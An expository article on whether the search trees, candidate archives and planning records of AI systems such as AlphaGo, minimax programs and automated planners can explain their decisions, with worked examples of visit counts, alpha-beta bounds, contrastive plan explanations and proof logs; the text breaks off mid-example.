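# Search trees and candidate archives as explanations of AI decisions

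## What do search systems record, and what would make the record an explanation?

Some artificial intelligence systems decide by explicit search. They examine alternatives, score them and store the results, so people can later inspect more than the decision itself. A system that plans moves or actions usually stores a search tree, which contains the positions or states it examined, linked by the actions that lead from one to the next. A system that evolves computer programs stores a candidate archive, which contains the programs it has generated and scored. Researchers call trying to explain such systems' choices explainable search. The question is whether a person can learn from the stored record why the system decided as it did.

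### One move, chosen in two ways

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, and shows how it selected one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, a three-time European champion. A program like this can choose a move by a short method or a long one.

The short way to choose a move is to run the position once through a policy network, a neural network that takes a state and returns a probability for each action. Silver and colleagues trained theirs on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict human experts' moves, and it predicted correctly in 57% of test positions. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, took about 3 milliseconds. The program could play fairly well from those probabilities alone. Without any search, a version trained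 further on games against earlier copies of itself won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The only record this method leaves is the network's internal numbers and a list of moves with percentages.

When AlphaGo searches before choosing a move, it builds a search tree with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many lines of play and runs more simulations of moves that look promising. Each move in the tree has a prior, the probability the policy network gave it before any search. AlphaGo scores the positions that the simulations reach with a value network, which estimates how good a state is, and with quick play-outs to the end of the game. For every move in the tree, it stores the prior, the average score of the simulations that followed the move, and the visit count, the number of simulations that passed through it. It then plays the move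 with the highest visit count.

For the game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues could therefore print the raw policy probabilities beside the value estimates, the averages and the share of simulations that each move received. They could also print the principal variation, the line of play the search judges best for both sides. Fan Hui, playing White, made a different reply from the one in that line, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the line's reply to his own. A list of percentages for Black's move would not have allowed that comparison, because it contains no reply for White.

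The two kinds of record can also conflict. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that commentators took for a mistake. Google Arts & Culture reports that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting it, and IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) gives the same figure. If that number is the prior, as seems likely, someone who had only the prior would expect AlphaGo to play elsewhere, and would have to look in the search for what outweighed the low prior.

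Some systems search over latent states, which are numbers that a network has learned to use in place of a position. The designers gave these numbers no meaning. A tree of latent states still has visit counts, but nobody can set up the board at one of its nodes and examine it.

A candidate archive stores the source code of programs, which a programmer can read and run, whereas a node in a search tree holds a state and a few statistics. The search alters existing programs to make new ones, and code called an evaluator runs each new program and scores it. If the archive also records parentage, a reader can trace a candidate's lineage, the chain of parent programs leading back to the starting program.

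### Log, replay, explanation, justification

A search tree or candidate archive may serve as an audit trail, a record from which someone else can later reconstruct how the system reached its decision. People who ask for an audit trail often want several things from it.

A log records what happened during a search, such as how many simulations went through each move. It does not guarantee replay, which is the ability to run the same step again and get the same result. AlphaGo's play-outs involve chance, and its search ran on 40 threads that did not wait for one another, so a second search from the same position can grow a different tree unless the log also records the random draws and the order of events. Even a perfect replay does not explain a move, because someone who found the move puzzling would only see the system produce it again.

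*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have found about how people explain things to each other, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution", which he distinguishes from explanation. A person may be able to build an explanation from the chain, but displaying it does not give them one. Displaying a search tree is an example of causal attribution. Miller doubts that lay users can interpret such a chain, however designers present it.

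A justification gives reasons why a decision was good, which may differ from the reasons it was made. "The move secures the corner" may be true, and may satisfy professional players, even if the corner didn't affect the program's choice. Miller points out that an explainer who wants to win trust and a listener who wants to understand have different goals, and that a less likely but more convincing account can suit the explainer better. A stored tree gives some protection against this because a sceptic can check it, but only for claims that the tree can contradict.

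### Tests for an account of a decision

A faithful explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an interpretation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. An interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open problem for language models, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and the proxies they use instead can lead to different conclusions.

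Explanations of a search are easier to check, but only partly. Anyone who has the tree can check whether the program examined a certain move and how many simulations it ran there, but the tree gives no comparable way to check why the value network scored a position as it did. An account of a search can therefore be right about the branches and uninformative about the scores, which fits the view in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that faithfulness comes in degrees. The paper also insists that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and cites methods whose output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights, and which therefore explain nothing about the model. A similar test would work on a search. Someone could shuffle the visit counts and averages in the tree and ask for the explanation again. If it stayed the same, it did not come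 from the tree.

The next test is whether the account answers a contrastive question, "why A rather than B?", where B is the foil. People who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else that they expected, even if they don't say so, and Miller regards this as one of the most important findings in the literature he surveys. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, applies the point to classifiers, where choosing the foil is itself a problem.

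Search trees look well suited to questions about why an agent chose one move over another. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that a contrast makes sense when fact and foil share most of their history, and two moves from the same position share all of it. But MCTS spends few simulations on moves that look bad early, and a surprised user may well ask about one of those. An explanation can also leave out a foil for no visible reason. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why an agent on a slippery grid went left. The explanation compared left with only two alternatives, and they concede that a user could not tell whether the missing action was unavailable, underexplored or ignored.

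Some contrastive questions involve more than one search tree. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes "why this output rather than the one I expected?" from "why this output now, when the algorithm gave another one last time?". Answering the second question from evidence requires records of both runs. Miller reports a dissenting view from Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that some why-questions have no foil and call for an unbroken causal chain. An accident investigator may want such a chain, and a comparison of two branches would not be enough.

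Miller also finds that statistics do not satisfy people as explanations unless they come with an underlying cause, which is a difficulty for MCTS. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest visit count, so "It had the highest visit count" is a faithful explanation of its choice. But it is nearly useless, because the listener will then ask why the search visited that move most.

A person must also be able to use the explanation. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, ask what the recipient will do with it. An expert might want to confirm that the system behaves as expected, learn from a surprising output, or act on the output. The earliest expert systems, which reasoned by explicit rules, could print the rules that had led to a conclusion, but critics complained that these traces lacked information about the system's goals and strategy. Čyras and colleagues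 conclude that a system is hardly explainable just because it works with symbols. The same is true of a system that works with a tree, and the way to find out whether a given display helps anyone is to watch people use it.

It also matters where the answer comes from. Recorded evidence is what the system stored at the time, a replay re-runs the same step, and new computation is a calculation first made after the event. The system of Lu and colleagues checks whether the saved tree holds enough to answer the user's question, and if not, it runs additional simulations from the relevant node. Those simulations might show that going right would probably have ended in a hole. That is useful to know and may well justify going left, but it cannot have been the planner's reason, because the planner did not have those simulations when it chose.

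*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) makes a common distinction between intrinsic explanations, where the agent's decision rule is readable by design, and post-hoc explanations, which researchers generate after training without relying on such readability. Search records do not fit neatly into either category. AlphaGo's networks are not readable, but its search tree was produced during the decision and helped determine it.

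### How much of the reasoning is in the tree?

MCTS researchers disagree about how much the search tree reveals. Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, argue that the tree contains much of the algorithm's reasoning because it shows where the algorithm chose to extend it at each step. Their intended application is automated driving, with seven possible actions such as harsh braking or a move to the left. They admit that such trees grow very large and that the information is scattered across the nodes. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, argue that one can decode relatively little from the tree itself, and that most of that is hard to put in human-readable form.

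Bustin and Goldman are right only if the search played a substantial part in the decision. In the type of system they study, neural networks supply the priors and the scores. If the program plays the move with the highest prior, the search may have done little more than confirm it, in which case most of the reason for the move lies in a network. The finished tree must also record how it grew. Visit counts are totals, so two searches can end with the same counts even if different moves led for most of each search.

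An explanation extracted from the tree must then include only what drove the choice, and Bustin and Goldman's examples give some cause to doubt that theirs do. They compute a number for how widely the tree spreads below each action. If the spread is narrower below the chosen action than below the others, their suggested explanation is that the algorithm is more confident in its future choices. If it is wider, the user reads that "the chosen action opens many possibilities for future actions". Both explanations sound like points in the action's favour. Yet by Bustin and Goldman's description, the algorithm usually takes the most visited action, not the one with the narrowest or widest subtree, so the explanations may describe the tree correctly without giving the reason for the choice.

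Whether the opposing claim holds depends heavily on the reader. Kowalski and colleagues want explanations that work without any knowledge of the domain, for more than 1,400 games in a system called Ludii, some of which hardly anyone knows how to play. In that setting "K12" is only a square on a board, but a driver already knows what "harsh braking" means, so the claim could hold for an obscure board game and fail for a car. The sample explanations from Kowalski and colleagues also do more with ordinary statistics than the claim suggests. For a position in MiniShogi, a small form of Japanese chess, averages from the search are enough to generate text that sorts the 14 available moves by how promising they are and reports that the player's winning chances have improved since the previous turn.

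Their best evidence comes from Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The program played a move with an estimated winning chance of 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, so it would have been plausible but false to explain the move as the one with the best chance of winning. The generated text instead cites an additional statistic, which counts the results of simulations where the move was played later as well as those where it was played first. This statistic can explain the choice because it also guides the search, so the same explanation would not be available for a plain MCTS program. The example therefore shows that a search that uses more statistics can yield a fuller explanation, but not that the tree from a plain search contains little information about that search.

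The two claims are partly about different things, since a tree can contain the reasons and still be unreadable. The authors disagree mainly about the remedy. Bustin and Goldman cut the tree down, assuming it already contains the answer, while Kowalski and colleagues make the search collect more information. Neither approach has much evidence about readers so far. Bustin and Goldman concentrate on theory and algorithms, and Kowalski and colleagues present a handful of sample explanations as a proof of concept.

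## What can be read directly from a search tree?

The dispute over how much a search tree reveals is easier to judge with examples. The simplest trees come from minimax, a method chess programs have used since the 1950s.

### Minimax with a depth limit

Minimax assumes that both players will always choose their best move. The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It then works backwards from the final positions, giving each earlier position the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

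No program can follow every line of chess to the end of the game, because there are about 10^47 possible positions (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). A practical program therefore stops at a depth limit and scores the positions it reaches there with an evaluation function, a quick formula that adds up features such as material (the number and importance of the pieces on the board).

Plaat gives a small tree as program code. The program has three moves (called X, Y and Z here), and the opponent has three replies to each. The scores measure material from the program's point of view.

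| Move | Score after the move | Scores after the three replies | Minimax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Y | 7 | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 3, 7, 1 | 1 |

With a depth limit of one move, the program plays Y, which leads to a position worth 7. With a limit of two, it plays X, because one reply to Y lowers the score to 2, while no reply to X lowers it below 3. A user who expected Y can find the reply that lowers its score in the tree. The user can also trace X's value of 3 to a single position at the end of one line of play.

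The explanation also stops at that position, because the tree contains no moves beyond the depth limit. If the opponent could win a piece on the following turn, the score of 3 would be wrong and the tree would not show it. Plaat warns that evaluation functions work well only in quiet positions, where no captures or other tactics are pending.

### Why alpha-beta leaves bounds

Few programs run minimax in full. Most use alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same value but skips positions that cannot affect it. On Plaat's tree, alpha-beta examines all three replies to X and finds that X is worth 3. It then examines the first reply to Y, which gives 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so Y is worth at most 2 and cannot be better than X, and the program skips the other replies. The first reply to Z gives 3, so Z is worth at most 3, and the program skips the other replies to Z as well.

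The search now has a value of 3 for X but only upper bounds for Y (at most 2) and Z (at most 3). Z is the worst of the three moves, worth only 1, but the program never examined the reply that shows this, which came last in the list. A reader who mistook the bounds for values would therefore wrongly rank Z above Y and level with X. The bounds are enough to explain why the program chose X rather than Z, since Z could not have been better, but not to determine how much worse Z was or whether Y was the better second choice.

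What the program records about the rejected moves also depends on the order in which it tried the moves. In the order Z, Y, X, it would have examined all nine final positions, recorded exact values for all three moves, and still played X. In the order X, Y, Z, it examined five, the minimum for a tree of this shape. Plaat gives the minimum for w moves per position and a depth of d as w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1. With ten moves per position and a depth of six, that is 1,999 final positions out of a million. Programs get close to the minimum by trying good moves first, so a well-tuned program leaves less information about its rejected moves than a badly tuned one. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

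An alpha-beta bound is a proof, given the depth limit and the evaluation function, but competitive chess programs also make cuts that rest on assumptions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several in Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. One assumes that moving is better than passing, which is usually but not always true in chess. Others reduce the search depth for moves that look unpromising. If such a rule removed a good move, the tree would show where the program stopped looking, but not that stopping was a mistake. The whole tree is also too large to read, since Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion in a one-minute search.

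### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

MCTS does not examine every move to the same depth. It repeats four steps, typically between 1,000 and 10,000 times for one decision:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it chooses by a rule that favours moves with good results so far and moves it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion. When it comes to a position with an untried move, it adds the position after that move to the tree.
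3. Playout. It plays on from there to the end of the game, with random moves in the simplest version, and notes the result.
4. Backpropagation. It goes back up the path, adds one visit to each position along it, and updates their results.

In Plaat's worked example, one move wins its first playout and another loses. The selection rule then scores the winning move at 1.83 and the losing move at 0.83, so the next simulation goes to the winning move. After four simulations the winning move has three visits and the losing move has one, so the tree holds only the result of a single random game for the losing move.

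AlphaGo's successors dropped the playout. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, in which one neural network supplies both the value of each new position and the priors for the moves from it. As in AlphaGo, each move in the tree has a prior P, a visit count N and an average value Q. AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi as well as Go, searches in the same way. At each position the program selects the move with the highest score, where

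score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The first term rewards moves that have done well. The second is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as they are visited more. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

### Three moves and a hundred simulations

Suppose c is 1.5, values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and 100 simulations have gone through three moves.

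| Move | Prior P | Average Q | Visits N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 44 | 9 / 45 = 0.200 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 52 | 5.25 / 53 = 0.099 | 0.599 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.75 / 5 = 0.150 | 0.600 |

If the search ends here, the program plays B, which has the most visits, although the network gave A the highest prior. If the simulations had been divided in proportion to the priors, A would have received 60, B 35 and C 5. B received 52 because the positions the search reached through it had better values. Nearly all of the extra 17 would otherwise have gone to A.

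The scores are used only to choose where the next simulation goes, not to make this final choice. The next simulation would go to A or C, which score slightly higher than B.

The three scores are almost equal because every visit to a move reduces its bonus, so the search keeps returning to whichever move has the highest score until the others catch up. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The two scores converge as the simulations continue, and the search never stops trying the worse machine. The worse machine's share of the simulations falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their total number, so making the search four times as long halves that share but doubles the machine's visit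 count. Forty visits may therefore mean much less in a long search than in a short one.

Because the scores end up nearly level, we can work backwards from them to the visit counts. A move's count must be about c · P · √(total visits) / (level − Q), minus 1. At a level of 0.60 this gives 44 for A, 51.5 for B and 4 for C. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, a 2020 paper from DeepMind and Columbia University, proves more generally that the shares of visits approximate the distribution that maximises average value minus a penalty for departing from the priors. The penalty shrinks as the search gets longer. A visit count is thus a compromise between the network's prediction and the simulation results, and after only 100 simulations the prediction still has a lot of weight.

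### What the tree settles

A reader can tell from the tree which move was chosen if they know the rule for choosing it. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play the most visited move in matches, but in training it chose moves at random in proportion to their visits. In the example, it would then play A 44% of the time and C 4% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's training runs also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so the prior used there was not exactly the one the network produced. A reader cannot recover any of these settings with certainty from the stored numbers.

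Plaat's reason for the rule is that a high average may come from only a few simulations, whereas a move gets many visits only if its average stays high. In the example, B averaged 0.50 over 52 simulations, against A's 0.40 over 44. The network rated A higher, but the search chose B because the positions that followed B had better values. For a choice like this, Bustin and Goldman have a good case that the tree contains much of the reasoning.

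The tree also shows the opponent's expected reply to B, which is the reply with the most visits. The first simulation through B stopped at the new position to evaluate it, and the other 51 each continued to one of the opponent's replies. Starting from the expected reply and repeatedly choosing the most-visited next move gives the principal variation. Visit counts fall along this line, so its later moves may depend on only one or two simulations each.

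B's value of 0.50 is harder to interpret than the 3 in the minimax example because it is an average over everything the search tried after B, rather than the value of a single position. The average includes replies that a good opponent would never make. Silver and colleagues see averaging as an advantage for playing strength, since a network's errors tend to cancel out, while minimax carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. But the average can mislead someone reading the tree. Kowalski and colleagues present a position from Breakthrough, a game in which players race to the far side of the board. The search had proved that the move it chose was a forced win, so the move's true value was 1, but its average was only 0.46.

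All of this also depends on saving the tree before the program discards part of it. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the tree below the move it had played, to reuse in the next search, and discarded the rest. In the example, the program would discard the statistics for A and C as soon as it played B.

### Moves the search hardly examined

C has a better average than A, yet A received eleven times as many simulations. The only recorded reason is C's low prior. C's score fell to 0.60 after 4 visits, but with B's prior and the same average, it would have taken 34. C's low count therefore reflects the network's prediction before the search, and the few simulations run through C went rather well.

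C has also had too few simulations to show whether it is better than B. One more could move C's average to anywhere between 0.16, clearly the worst of the three moves, and 0.56, clearly the best. One more simulation of B could only move B's average to between 0.47 and 0.51. Finding C's value would require new computation.

Kowalski and colleagues' samples show that a move's average can be misleading when it has few visits. In a game of Connect Four, one move had five visits and an average of +0.20, which looks slightly favourable, but the search had already proved that it lost by force. The search could prove this because it used an enhancement that stores a pessimistic and an optimistic bound for each move, much as alpha-beta does. For nearly all the other moves in the samples, the bounds are still −1 and +1, so the search had proved nothing about them.

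The same explanation probably applies to the Gomoku position in which 95 moves had higher estimated winning chances than the move the program played. The program ran 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the other 220. One alternative had five visits and an average of −0.60, which is what four losses and one win would produce. Another had an estimated winning chance of 100%. The generated text sorts the moves by these estimates and describes 89 of them as a "highly likely win" and 84 as a "highly likely loss". Many of these labels probably reflect a few lucky or unlucky simulations, because if the 89 moves really were likely wins, the program blundered by playing a move with a winning chance of 55%.

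A low visit count is evidence against a move when the move's prior was high. If a move with A's prior of 0.60 had only 10 visits and the scores had levelled out at 0.60, its average would have to be about −0.22. Such a move would have had a high prior but done badly in the search. A reader therefore has to check a move's prior and average before taking a low visit count as evidence against it.

The visit count can also lag behind what the search has found. Suppose that from now on every simulation through C reaches a winning position. The selection rule would keep choosing C, but C would need 49 more visits to overtake B. If time ran out after 40, the tree would show C with an average of 0.95 and 44 visits, and the program would still play B. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* lists this delay among the weaknesses of choosing by visit count, particularly in short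 searches. A reader could still notice the problem here by looking at C's average in the tree.

Moves with no visits give the reader even less information. AlphaGo Zero sets Q to 0 for every move it has not yet tried, and 0 is also the value of an even position on its scale. An average of 0 beside a visit count of 0 in a stored tree is therefore a placeholder, although it looks like an estimate that the move leads to an even game. If the example had a fourth move with a prior of 0.001, and B's average remained at 0.50, the search would need more than 110,000 simulations before it tried that move once. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move in training. Even if the fourth move won the game outright, the tree would contain no information about it except the network's low prior.

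## How do planning systems answer "why this plan and not another"?

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Someone first writes a model of the task, which lists the starting facts, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. The planner then searches for a plan, preferably one with a low total cost. Like a game program, it examines many possible futures, which it could store in a search tree. Researchers who explain plans have mostly ignored that tree. If a user asks why the plan doesn't include some other action, the researchers change the task to require that action and run the planner again. This avoids relying on branches that the original search hardly examined, but the answer is then evidence about the task rather than about how the planner chose the original plan.

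### Explaining the algorithm, the model or the plan

In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) set out a programme for this field and list six questions users might ask: why did you do that, why didn't you do something else, why is your proposal better than mine, why can't you do that, why do I need to replan now, and why do I not need to?

They doubt that an account of the search would answer these questions. Many planners choose actions that reduce a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is then a true answer to almost any question about an action, but the user learns nothing from it. Showing that one action had a better heuristic value than another is not much better, because the value means little to anyone but the programmer. Explaining a move in Go by saying "it had the highest visit count" has the same weakness.

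Fox and colleagues think the model is a better starting point. Planning researchers try to write models that describe what can be done without hinting at how to search, a principle they call "axioms, not advice". A user can therefore understand the model without knowing how the planner works.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, survey the work that followed and sort explanations by what they explain:

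- Explanations of the algorithm describe the steps of the search. One system displays the search tree interactively. The survey considers such explanations useful mainly for debugging.
- Explanations of the model show how the description of the task leads to the plan, whichever algorithm found it.
- Explanations of the plan summarise or simplify the plan itself, for example by describing a robot's route in words.

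Most of the work in the survey explains the model, because anyone who has the model can check that a plan reaches the goal and calculate its cost without knowing how the planner found the plan.

The simplest explanation gives an action's purpose by tracing its effects to the later actions that depend on them, and so on to the goal. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. This looked odd, but the change was needed for the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network. Producing this explanation requires only the plan and the model, not a search. However, it doesn't show that no other action would have worked, which is often what the user wants to know.

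### Turning the question into a constraint

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all. The study focused on users who know the model well, and others may ask different questions.

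Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by model restriction, which has four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan has one feature rather than another.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint that the original plan does not meet.
3. It adds the constraint to the model. Any plan for the restricted model also solves the original task.
4. The planner solves the restricted model, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

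The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

Their running example is a warehouse with six shelves and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 must go to shelf 6, and pallet 2, which starts on shelf 6, must go to shelf 1. A robot has to prepare a shelf before either robot can put a pallet there, and it can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. Only one robot at a time can be at a shelf. The best plan is the one that takes the least time.

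In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. A user notices that Tom visits shelf 6 early and asks why Tom does not load pallet 2 there. The system adds a fact to the model, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", which only that action can make true, and includes it in the goal. An ordinary planner can then solve the restricted task without changes to its code.

| | Original plan | Restricted plan |
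|---|---|---|
| Robot that prepares shelves 1 and 6 | Tom | Tom |
| Robot that carries pallet 2 | Jerry | Tom |
| Time when Jerry reaches shelf 6 with pallet 1 | 11.002 | 22.002 |
| Total cost | 20.003 | 23.502 |

The user's suggestion adds 3.499 to the cost, but the user has to compare the two plans to work out why. Tom has to prepare shelf 1 before loading pallet 2, then go back to shelf 6 for the pallet. Jerry reaches shelf 5 at about time 8 and waits there for 11 time units until Tom leaves.

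Krarup and colleagues report that the original plan is optimal, so no plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 can have a lower cost than the original. But one of those plans may cost less than 23.502, because a planner often returns a valid plan rather than the best one. The suggestion therefore adds at most 3.499 to the cost. If nobody knew that the original plan was optimal, a restricted plan with a higher cost would be weak evidence in the original's favour, while one with a lower cost would prove that the original was not the best.

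A planner can also meet the constraint without making serious use of the action the user suggested. Fox and colleagues point out that it might undo the action and return to the original plan. In the warehouse, when the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner returns a plan costing 23.004 in which Tom prepares shelf 4 and nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues then add a stricter constraint, which requires the action to start a chain of effects that leads to part of the goal. In the new plan, which costs 29.003, Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4, immediately picks it up again and carries it to shelf 6. This meets the stricter constraint, but I doubt any user would accept it as a serious attempt to use shelf 4.

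Repeated questions can lead the user towards a reason that was already in the model. Fox and colleagues give an example with two planetary rovers, where the original plan takes 53.003 time units and Rover 0 collects a rock sample. A user asks why Rover 1 doesn't collect it. When Rover 0 is barred from that task, the planner finds a plan that takes 63.006 time units, in which Rover 1 does everything. The user asks why Rover 0 isn't used. Required to include it, the planner sends Rover 0 to the sample site and leaves it there. When Rover 0 must achieve one of the goals without taking the sample, the planner finds no plan, because Rover 0 cannot reach the soil sample site and only Rover 1 carries the right camera for the photograph. Fox and colleagues got this reason from the task description, since it doesn't appear in any of the new plans.

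### Correcting the user's model

A user may also object to a plan because they misunderstand the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call an explanation based only on the planner's own model a soliloquy. They propose model reconciliation, in which the explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model of the task.

One example is Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Its plan for taking a block to another location is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The user doesn't know that tucking is necessary and expects the same plan without that step. The explanation is a single correction to the user's understanding of the robot: moving requires a tucked arm.

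The formal condition compares costs in different models. Let cost(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, counted as infinite if the plan fails there, and let best(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan needs explaining when it is optimal in the planner's model R but not in the user's model H:

cost(π, R) = best(R), but cost(π, H) > best(H)

A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all consistent with R, that turn H into a model H′ in which the plan is optimal:

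cost(π, H′) = best(H′)

If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the user's expected plan costs 3. After the correction, the three-action plan fails in the user's model because the arm is not tucked, so 4 is the lowest possible cost and the condition holds.

The system searches through possible versions of the user's model to find the shortest explanation. It starts from H, makes one correction at a time and checks whether the plan has become optimal.

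The shortest explanation may stop working once the user learns more. The user in the example also doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If the user later learns only the first of these facts, the robot's plan will seem to fail, because as far as the user knows, nothing in it lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. In this example, a monotonic explanation needs two corrections, that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

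The method makes the strong assumptions that the system has the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. Krarup and colleagues do not need the first assumption, since their users ask for the comparisons they want. Some evidence suggests that people can use these corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues' survey reports that participants in a later study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), could tell from such explanations whether a plan had the property in question, such as being optimal.

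A sceptic can check each correction because it has to agree with the planner's model. The survey also describes work that drops this requirement and generates false corrections that satisfy the user, so its explanations would be plausible but not faithful.

### When a new plan is not enough

Planning systems compute most of these answers after the plan is made. The restricted warehouse plan was computed only when the user asked about Tom, and the system looks for corrections to the user's model only once it has a plan to justify. Even the explanation of an action's purpose is usually computed afterwards, although anyone with the stored plan and model can repeat that computation.

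One of Fox and colleagues' examples does use recorded evidence. An underwater vehicle is inspecting a series of points, and its control system keeps a list of the facts the rest of the plan depends on. At time 215.329, the vehicle observes that two waypoints are not connected after all, and the system stores the change. The plan requires the vehicle to travel between them at time 401.494, so the system calls for a new plan.

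New computation is often enough to show whether a plan was reasonable. It may even be better than the search record, because it can cover an alternative that the original search left out. But an auditor may want to know, for example, whether the planner considered letting Tom carry pallet 2. The restricted plan doesn't show that, so the auditor would need the original search tree, or a replay with the same model, planner version and time limit.

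A re-run can also mislead because, as Krarup and colleagues note, adding a constraint may change the order in which a planner explores its options, for reasons specific to its implementation. Some of the difference between two plans may therefore have nothing to do with the user's question. If the re-run finds a better plan, the auditor learns that the first plan was not optimal, but not why the planner missed the better one. Krarup and colleagues say their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process, because their method works independently of the planner.

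The distinction between justifying a plan and explaining why the search ended with it matters less for a planner that stops only when it has ruled out every lower-cost plan, because the absence of a lower-cost plan does both. The auditor then needs to know whether the planner did rule out the alternatives.

### Searches that leave a proof

A validator can easily check a plan by carrying out its steps in the model and testing whether they reach the goal. It is much harder to check a claim that no better plan exists, or that no plan exists at all, because the claim is about every possible plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that a planner may return nothing either because the task has no solution or because the planner could not find one. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) observes that,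 without further evidence, users who are told a task is unsolvable have to trust the planner blindly.

SAT researchers already had a remedy. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Anyone can check such a choice once the solver finds it. If the solver reports that none exists, it can supply a proof log, which is a list of derived conditions that ends in a contradiction. An independent program then checks each step of the log.

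Suppose there are two variables, p and q, and four conditions: at least one of them is true, if p is true then q is true, if q is true then p is true, and they are not both true. The solver's first logged step is "q is true". To check it, the checker assumes that q is false. The first condition then makes p true, and the second makes q true, which contradicts the assumption, so the step is valid. With q true, the third condition makes p true, which violates the fourth, so no values of p and q satisfy all four conditions.

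The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't need information about why the solver derived "q is true" first, or what it tried before that. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) report in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* that SAT competitions require such proofs, in standard formats such as DRAT, and that formally verified checkers exist.

Dold and colleagues apply the idea to the claim that no cheaper plan exists. Consider a van that has to get from a depot to a customer. The roads, which run both ways, have these costs: depot to A, 2; depot to B, 3; A to the customer, 5; B to the customer, 3. The planner sends the van through B at a cost of 6. As evidence that nothing is cheaper, it supplies a list of situations:

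- at the depot, having spent 0 or more
- at A, having spent 2 or more
- at B, having spent 3 or more
- at the customer, having spent 6 or more

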